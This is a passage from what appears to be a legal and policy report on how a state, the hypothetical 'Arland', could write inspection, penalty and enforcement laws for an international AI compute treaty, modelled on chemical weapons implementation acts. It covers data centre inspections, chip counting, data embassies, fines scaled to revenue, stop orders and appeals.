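Some measures would change how the data center works. Scher and Thiergart suggest slowing the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. A duty to "tolerate" monitoring would not cover this, so the law would need a separate power to order such changes.

Searches of people leaving would be sensitive too, especially if foreign officials did them on a public road. The German clause in Tanzman and Kellman's prototype lets chemical inspectors check vehicles leaving a site but exempts private passenger cars. An AI law could not easily include the same exemption, because an eight-chip server fits in a car and a copy of a model may fit in a pocket. As a compromise, local police could do the searches while an inspector watched.

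The British ban on court cases would be risky to copy under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The ban lasts until an inspection ends, and monitoring under the agreement would be continuous, so a company could never go to court. A host state could instead require a new warrant every year and let the operator challenge it while monitoring continues.

### Managed access when customers share a building

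Managed access lets inspectors check what they need while the site protects unrelated secrets. The CWC's Verification Annex lists ways to do this in a challenge inspection, such as removing sensitive papers, covering equipment, logging off computers and letting inspectors choose a limited number of buildings to enter. If a state withholds any access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation.

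Some of these methods, such as logging off the computers, would defeat the purpose of inspecting a data center, because inspectors come to find out what the computers are doing. The American act's list of protected information would also cause trouble, because it keeps inspectors away from research data unless the treaty requires otherwise. In a data center, research data could include the code for a training run.

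It would be better to separate access to the chips from access to customers' data, because inspectors only need to see the hardware to count chips. The operator could cover screens and customers' names, and show logs that identify each job only by its reference number. Inspectors would look at a customer's code only if they found a discrepancy, and then only at the code for the job in question, on a computer that stays in the building.

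Choosing servers at random would further limit how much inspectors see. Suppose the operator has secretly emptied 89 of the 8,875 servers at Arland's site, about 1 percent, and moved their 712 chips elsewhere. If inspectors open 300 servers at random, about 3 percent of the total, their chance of finding at least one empty server is roughly 1 − (1 − 300/8,875)⁸⁹, or about 95 percent. If only nine servers were empty, the chance would fall to about 27 percent.

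Even a 1 percent gap is worth finding, because 712 chips could complete a training run at the draft's limit in about six weeks. The inspectors must choose the servers themselves, only after they arrive. Taking one server out of service can stop a job that runs on thousands of chips, so the operator should have time to move the work first. Meanwhile, an inspector would need to watch the chosen servers in case somebody put borrowed chips into them.

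The inspectors' luggage is another risk to customers. Under the British act, officials may not search the samples and approved equipment that inspectors carry. That rule is suitable for chemical samples, but a storage drive could hold a valuable stolen AI model. Arland's law should exclude data storage from this protection or require all drives to stay at the site. The American ban on sending samples abroad conflicts with the CWC, but a similar ban for customers' data would be reasonable if the AI agreement allowed it.

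### Tenants, remote operators and investors

An AI law also has to settle whose consent counts when several companies share a data center. The American act requires notice to both the owner and whoever is in charge of the premises, but only one of them has to consent. The British authorisation covers an area regardless of who occupies it, so the question doesn't arise. A warrant for a shared data center should likewise cover the whole building, including locked rooms. Otherwise, an operator could let the inspectors in and then say it had no key to the room they wanted to see.

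Inspectors with full access to the building may still find nobody there who can help them. Arland's local staff might only replace broken parts, while engineers abroad control the software. Those engineers could stop a job, delete its files or lock everyone in Arland out of the system. The law should require the operator to have someone in the country at all times with the passwords and authority to show inspectors the logs. It should also ban anyone from deleting relevant records once the operator receives notice. That ban would be hard to enforce against an engineer abroad, so it would be safer to have the records copied automatically to a separate computer in Arland.

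Arland may also have made promises to attract the operator. Some investment contracts contain a stabilization clause, in which the state agrees either to exempt the investor from later changes in the law or to compensate it for the cost of those changes. Such a clause would not normally stop parliament from passing an inspection law, but the operator could claim damages, perhaps before an arbitration tribunal outside the country. Even an unsuccessful claim can take years. Philip Morris challenged Australia's plain-packaging rules for cigarettes under an investment treaty in 2011, and the tribunal did not dismiss the case until 2015.

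Arland could put an exception for treaty inspections into all its new contracts. It would have to renegotiate old ones or accept the risk of a claim. Paying for lost computing time might make operators less likely to sue, and the British act lets the government reimburse people for the costs of a chemical inspection. The AI agreement could also provide that inspections do not breach investment treaties between its members.

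### Data embassies

Some governments have gone further and given up part of their authority over foreign data by hosting data embassies, which are servers that one country keeps in another but controls itself. Estonia signed the first data embassy agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 so that it could store copies of important government databases abroad. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian server rooms without Estonia's consent. If Arland had made the same promise to another country, inspectors with a warrant from Arland's courts would still need that country's consent to enter.

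Copies of government databases need few or no AI chips, but newer plans are more ambitious. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for public comment. It described three kinds of data center:

- **Private hub:** A foreign government has the site for its own use, with privileges and immunities that it agrees with Saudi Arabia.
- **Extended hub:** An operator runs the site under the foreign country's law, again on the basis of an agreement between the two governments.
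- **Virtual hub:** A service provider in Saudi Arabia stores customers' data under the law of a designated foreign country.

The draft may have changed since. A 2018 Bahraini law applies foreign law to data that foreign customers store in Bahrain's data centers.

These arrangements would obstruct inspections to different degrees. Immunity for the premises, as in Luxembourg or perhaps a private hub, could keep inspectors out altogether. If foreign law covers only the data, as in Bahrain or a virtual hub, the host state could probably still let inspectors in to count chips, but might not be able to show them a customer's files or logs.

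If the host state and the foreign government both join the AI agreement, the simplest solution is for members to waive such immunity for inspections. If the foreign government does not join, Arland could let it keep storage servers but no large cluster of AI chips. Arland's act should forbid ministers to sign a data embassy agreement without one of these conditions. Arland would have to renegotiate any existing data embassy agreement.

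### A visit to Arland

Suppose Arland has adopted the kit's procedure with strict time limits, and the AI agreement sets 48 hours' notice for a routine visit. The operator has eight hours to object, and a judge has twelve hours to decide on a warrant.

| Time | If the operator consents | If the operator refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | The treaty body notifies Arland's authority | The same |
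| Monday, 11:00 | The authority notifies the operator, the building's owner and any tenants | The same |
| Monday, 19:00 | The deadline passes and the law presumes consent | The operator objects just before the deadline |
| Monday, 21:00 | – | The authority applies for a warrant |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | – | The judge grants the warrant |
| Tuesday, 15:00 | The inspectors land and meet their escorts | The same; the operator files an appeal |
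| Wednesday, 09:00 | The inspectors enter | The guard refuses; the escorts show the warrant and call the police |
| Wednesday, 10:00 | The inspectors choose 300 servers | The inspectors enter |

With these rules, the refusal delays the inspectors by one hour. If an appeal suspended the warrant, they might wait for weeks while the operator moved its chips. If two inspectors take 15 minutes to open a server and read its serial numbers, they would need 75 hours to check 300 servers. A team of ten, working in pairs, could finish in 15 hours, or about two working days.

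This schedule is too slow for a challenge inspection with a 24-hour limit. The authority would have to apply for a warrant as soon as the Executive Council called for the inspection, without first asking the owner for consent. The Canadian clause allows this if officials have good reason to expect a refusal, which they probably would if the owner were hiding a cluster.

Even a routine visit gives the operator a lot of warning. Arland's site could complete four ten-hour training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each between the notice and the inspectors' arrival. The American limits on how often inspectors can visit a chemical plant would make little sense for a data center. To find out how the chips had been used, the inspectors would need logs and sensor readings from the whole period since their last visit.

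## Punishing refusal, concealment and false reports

Under Arland's timetable, an operator that refuses entry delays the inspectors by an hour and faces no penalty. The law must therefore punish anyone who obstructs inspectors. It must also punish anyone who does what the treaty bans, such as training a model above the limit, and anyone who fails to make a required declaration or makes a false one.

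The penalties for refusal, concealment and false reports have to be set in relation to each other. A company that has trained a forbidden model will probably turn inspectors away if the fine for doing so is small.

### The offences in the chemical kit

Six clauses of the OPCW's 2010 kit punish the core offences, such as making, moving or using a chemical weapon, and four more punish breaches of the rules on scheduled chemicals. One clause covers obstruction, and another covers breaches of the licensing and declaration rules. The OPCW notes that this last clause also covers false or misleading information, although the text does not mention such information. A drafter should add an explicit reference to it, because courts tend to read criminal laws narrowly.

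The kit doesn't specify the state of mind an offence requires, and countries have made different choices. In the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the core offence applies to people who act "knowingly". New Zealand's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1996* punishes anyone who "intentionally or recklessly" uses riot control agents in warfare, so taking a known risk is enough. In the United Kingdom, people who possess a chemical weapon have a defence if they prove that they had no reason to suspect what it was or reported it as soon as they reasonably could. An AI law could give the same defence to an operator that discovers a customer's forbidden training run and reports it promptly.

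The British *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* punishes lying in declarations more heavily than carelessness. A company that does not answer an official notice commits an offence unless it has a reasonable excuse, but the heavier penalty for a false statement applies only if the person knew it was false. This distinction would suit a chip register with 71,000 lines, which will almost certainly contain honest mistakes.

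The OPCW advises states to make sure that "person" includes companies. Otherwise, a prosecutor could charge the guard at Arland's gate but not the operator that told the guard to keep it shut.

Under the kit, refusing consent to an inspection is not an offence until a court has issued a warrant. This is fair, because the right to make the government seek a warrant would mean little if using it were a crime. In Arland's timetable, the operator may lawfully object on Monday evening, but the guard who refuses on Wednesday, after the judge has granted the warrant, commits an offence.

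But the clause exempts the person who has not consented, not just the refusal. Read literally, it could protect an operator that objected and then deleted its logs. An AI law should exempt only the refusal, and make it a separate offence to move chips or destroy records after receiving notice.

### Offences committed abroad

Outside the state's territory, the kit's offences apply only to human beings, either nationals of the state or anyone in a foreign place that the state controls. By July 2025, 132 states had told the OPCW that their penal laws fully covered nationals abroad. The British core ban goes further than the kit by binding British companies anywhere in the world. The American ban also covers attacks on US nationals abroad, whoever commits them.

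Rules based on nationality would not cover a foreign engineer who wipes the logs of Arland's site from an office in another country. Arland's act should treat interference with a data center in Arland as an offence committed there, wherever the person was at the time. Extradition treaties commonly require an offence that carries at least a year in prison in both countries, so Arland probably could not have the engineer extradited for an offence punishable only by a fine.

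### American and British penalties

| Wrong | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Making, holding or using a chemical weapon | Any term of years in prison; death or life imprisonment if somebody dies; civil penalty of up to $100,000 | Up to life imprisonment |
| Failing to report or keep records | Civil penalty of up to $9,624; up to a year in prison if done knowingly | Fine |
| Knowingly giving false information | Up to five years in prison under a general law on false statements | Up to two years in prison, a fine or both |
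| Refusing or obstructing inspectors | Civil penalty of up to $48,119 for each day; up to a year in prison if done knowingly | Fine |

The 1998 act set American civil penalties of $5,000 for missing records and $25,000 for refused inspections. The Department of Commerce last raised them in January 2025, and those amounts were still current in August 2026, according to the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. The British fines have no upper limit in the higher courts. *Removal of limit on certain fines on conviction by magistrates' court* (2012) also removed a £5,000 cap in the lower courts of England and Wales.

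In both countries, someone hiding a chemical weapon could face life in prison for the weapon but at most a year, or a fine, for keeping inspectors out. This gap matters less if the police can enter anyway and find the weapon. In a data center, the evidence may be gone before the police enter, so the penalty for obstruction that hides a forbidden training run should be close to the penalty for the run itself.

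British authorities seem to have little reason to use these penalties against chemical companies. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports that all five OPCW inspections in 2025 ended without incident, and it mentions no prosecutions. But a chemical company with nothing to hide gains little from refusing an inspection, so this record doesn't show that a fine would be enough to deter an AI operator.

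According to the OPCW, 150 of the 193 states parties reported full penal sanctions for the core bans in July 2025, and 139 reported them for the bans on scheduled chemicals. Only 118 had full access rules, a category that includes penalties. States seem readier to punish the use of a chemical weapon than a refusal to admit inspectors, although many of them have no plants to inspect. An AI agreement would depend heavily on penalties for refusing inspectors access.

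### *Bond v. United States*

A law that copies the CWC's purpose-based definition of a chemical weapon can cover almost any harmful use of a toxic chemical. After Carol Anne Bond discovered that her husband had made another woman pregnant, she repeatedly put a toxic chemical on the woman's mailbox, front door knob and car door handles. The woman suffered only a minor burn, easily treated with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the US chemical weapons act, and she pleaded guilty to possessing a chemical weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014).

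In June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Bond (SCOTUSblog's *Bond v. United States*). The majority reasoned that an ordinary speaker would not say she had used a chemical weapon. It also wanted a clear sign from Congress before applying a federal law to purely local crimes, which U.S. states normally punish (the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (2014)).

The second reason matters mainly in federal countries, but judges anywhere may narrow a broad offence in ways its drafters did not expect. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, three eight-chip servers in a university basement would form an illegal undeclared cluster. If the professor who ran them faced the same prison term as a company hiding a thousand chips, a court might look for a reason to exclude the professor from the offence, and the company's lawyers could then use that reason too.

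Arland could avoid this by grading its offences. Failing to declare a small cluster would lead to a warning or an administrative fine. Prison would be for people who knowingly exceeded the training limit or hid a large cluster.

### Fines and the revenue of Arland's site

If Arland's operator rented out its 71,000 chips for $2 an hour each, and they were in use 80 percent of the time, the site would earn about $1 billion a year, or $2.7 million a day.

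Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model for withholding information, supplying false information or refusing access for an evaluation. The fine can be up to 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines for breaking the Act's bans, such as the ban on some kinds of social scoring, can reach 7 percent or €35 million.

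American states have set fixed maximum fines. California's 2025 law on frontier AI allows up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those maximums were $10 million and $30 million before an agreement to cut them. These laws apply to AI developers, not to data center operators as such, but their maximums can still be compared with the site's revenue.

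| Maximum penalty | Amount for Arland's site | Time the site takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| US chemical act, one missing record | $9,624 | 5 minutes |
| US chemical act, one day's refusal | $48,119 | 25 minutes |
| California, one violation | $1 million | 9 hours |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 26 hours |
| EU, 3 percent of turnover | $30 million | 11 days |
| EU, 7 percent of turnover | $70 million | 26 days |

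A fixed sum that is trivial for this operator could ruin a small company. A penalty set as a share of turnover adjusts to the size of the company but does little against a new company with no sales. The EU's combination of a percentage and a fixed amount deals with both problems.

The law also has to specify whose turnover counts. Arland should use the turnover of the whole group that the operator belongs to, because the group could arrange its contracts so that the local subsidiary earns very little. If the group's turnover is $100 billion, a 3 percent fine could be $3 billion, or three years of the site's revenue.

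Whether such fines would work depends on what the company gains and on its chance of getting caught. The operator could rent out the 702,000 chip-hours needed for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP for $1.4 million. A fine of $1 million would be less than that income. A fine of $30 million would outweigh it if the operator thought it had at least a 5 percent chance of getting caught.

The customer is harder to deter because it keeps the model even if it is caught. If a forbidden model were worth $100 million to the customer and inspectors caught one hidden run in four, the fine would have to exceed $400 million to deter it. Few parliaments would set a fine that high, and the customer might have no assets in Arland to pay it.

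A daily fine works better than a single one when a refusal continues. But under the American chemical act, a year of refusal would cost at most $17.6 million, less than 2 percent of the site's revenue, and a company could treat that as a fee. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would set a much higher fine of at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced AI system without taking part in a federal testing program. That is more than a third of the site's daily revenue.

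### Stop orders, licences, seizure and power cuts

Closing Arland's site for eleven days would cost the operator about as much as the 3 percent fine and would also stop any forbidden work. The chemical laws contain several powers of this kind.

The kit provides for the immediate seizure of a suspected chemical weapons factory and requires the factory to close for good if the suspicion proves correct. The British act's procedure is slower. The minister first serves a notice that gives reasons and invites a reply, and can later order the owner to destroy or alter the building. If the owner doesn't comply, a magistrate can authorize officials to do the work at the owner's expense. The U.S. Code lets federal courts order a company to stop a violation or do what the treaty requires.

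A ten-hour training run would be over before most courts had scheduled a hearing. Arland's authority should therefore be able to stop a suspicious job at once, for perhaps 72 hours, and need a judge's approval to extend the stop. The order should cover as little as possible, because hospitals and banks may be running ordinary software in the same halls. Stopping one customer's job would not affect them.

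An AI law should require a licence for large clusters. If it required only declarations, as the kit does for Schedule 2 plants, the authority would have no licence to withdraw as a punishment. With licensing, the authority could add conditions to the licence after a first offence, such as a ban on large training jobs, and withdraw it only after a serious or repeated offence.

Under the American chemical act, the president can suspend or revoke the export privileges of anyone who breaks the core ban, after offering them a hearing. Arland could similarly sanction an operator by stopping it from importing new chips. This would hurt a company that needs to replace its hardware every few years, without interrupting service to existing customers.

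Seizing the chips is much more drastic. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of an H100 at about $31,000, so 71,000 of them would have cost about $2.2 billion new. Arland probably has nowhere else to run or even store them, so officials would have to seal them where they are. The investment fund that owns 20,000 of the chips may have done nothing wrong. Under the British act, a court must let anyone who claims an interest in property argue against its forfeiture, and Arland should copy that rule.

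The grid company can cut the power without anyone entering the building. But backup generators could keep the chips running until the fuel ran out, and a sudden cut could damage equipment and harm other tenants. Limiting the supply would be gentler but less effective, because with a tenth of its power the site could still run about 7,100 chips, enough to complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about four days. Power cuts seem best as a last resort when an operator ignores a stop order, and the law should also let the authority block fuel deliveries.

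### Personal liability of managers

A company may treat a fine as a cost of doing business and pass it on to shareholders, but managers have to serve a prison sentence themselves. Under the British act, if a company commits an offence, a director or manager is also guilty if they consented to it, connived at it or let it happen through neglect. Including neglect makes it harder for managers to protect themselves by not asking questions.

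In Arland, the people who make decisions may live abroad. A law that punished only whoever was in charge of the building might send a local site manager to prison for following orders. To avoid this, the law could require the operator to name a senior executive who is personally responsible for declarations and inspections and has the power to stop jobs. The local manager should have a defence if they reported the problem to the authority.

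### Criminal or administrative penalties

Administrative penalties are faster and easier to impose. Under the American chemical act, a company has 15 days to ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who needs only to find that a violation is more likely than not. The judge sets the penalty based on factors including the gravity of the violation, the company's ability to pay, its record and whether it has an internal compliance program. Administrative fines are also useful in countries whose criminal law does not apply to companies.

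If a violation is a crime, courts can send people to prison, the police have stronger powers to search for evidence, and it is easier to get help from foreign prosecutors. A conviction also carries a stigma that a large company may fear more than the fine. But a prosecutor has to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, and it could be hard to prove what an engineer intended from a few missing log files.

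The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* leaves this choice open. Article IX requires proportionate penalties for forbidden research, strong enough to deter it, and laws that allow those penalties. A note to the draft suggests that states might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. This could allow an international court to act if a national prosecutor did not, but neither the United States nor China belongs to the International Criminal Court.

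Arland could use both administrative fines and criminal prosecution. The authority would fine operators for late or careless declarations and for the first days of a refusal. Prosecutors would handle knowing lies, destroyed evidence and forbidden training runs. The act should specify when the authority must hand a case over to prosecutors, because many legal systems do not allow the state to punish the same conduct twice.

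### When the offender is a major investor

Arland's government may not want to punish its largest foreign investor. The operator pays taxes, employs local people and can threaten to build its next site elsewhere. A minister who spent years attracting the operator might excuse its refusal to let inspectors in as a misunderstanding.

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a prosecution for obstructing an inspection needs the consent of a government minister, and a prosecution for the core offences needs the consent of the Attorney General. This protects companies from reckless prosecutions, but a similar rule in Arland could let one minister protect the operator.

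Arland could reduce this risk by giving the decision to an independent prosecutor and letting some penalties start automatically. A daily fine could begin as soon as the escorts recorded a refusal in writing, so a minister who wanted to help the operator would have to cancel it publicly. The authority could also report every violation and penalty to the treaty body. A determined government could still get around these measures if parliament changed the law.

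If the AI agreement required members to punish their companies for violations abroad, as the British core ban does, a prosecutor in the operator's home state could act when Arland's would not. That prosecutor might face similar pressure, especially if the company were a national champion, but the company would then escape prosecution only if both governments declined to act.

### Appeals and compensation

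Strong powers are easier to accept if companies can challenge them. Under the American chemical act, the head of the national authority can change an administrative judge's decision within 30 days, and the company then has another 30 days to go to a federal appeals court. British ministers can create a right of appeal for companies that lose a licence.

An appeal can suspend payment of a fine without much harm, but it should not let work restart after a stop order. Arland's court should hear appeals against stop orders within days, and the state should pay compensation if the order was unjustified. Three days of lost revenue for the whole site would be about $8 million, which many governments could afford. A month would cost $82 million, which might make a small state afraid to act. The members of the AI agreement could share this cost through a common fund, particularly when the treaty body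 had asked for the stop.

The British rules on compensation are narrower. If officials destroy a suspected weapon, a court can compensate someone who lost money and received no notice, but not if the destruction would have gone ahead anyway. For data centers, a fairer test would be whether the authority had reasonable grounds when it gave the order. An operator whose missing logs caused the suspicion should get less compensation or none.

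The law also needs penalties for officials who leak secrets. In the United States, an official or OPCW staff member who deliberately leaks a company's confidential information can go to prison for up to five years, five times the maximum for knowingly turning inspectors away. A data center's secrets may be worth far more than a chemical recipe, so Arland has good reason to punish leaks severely, but it should not treat locking out inspectors as a much smaller offence.
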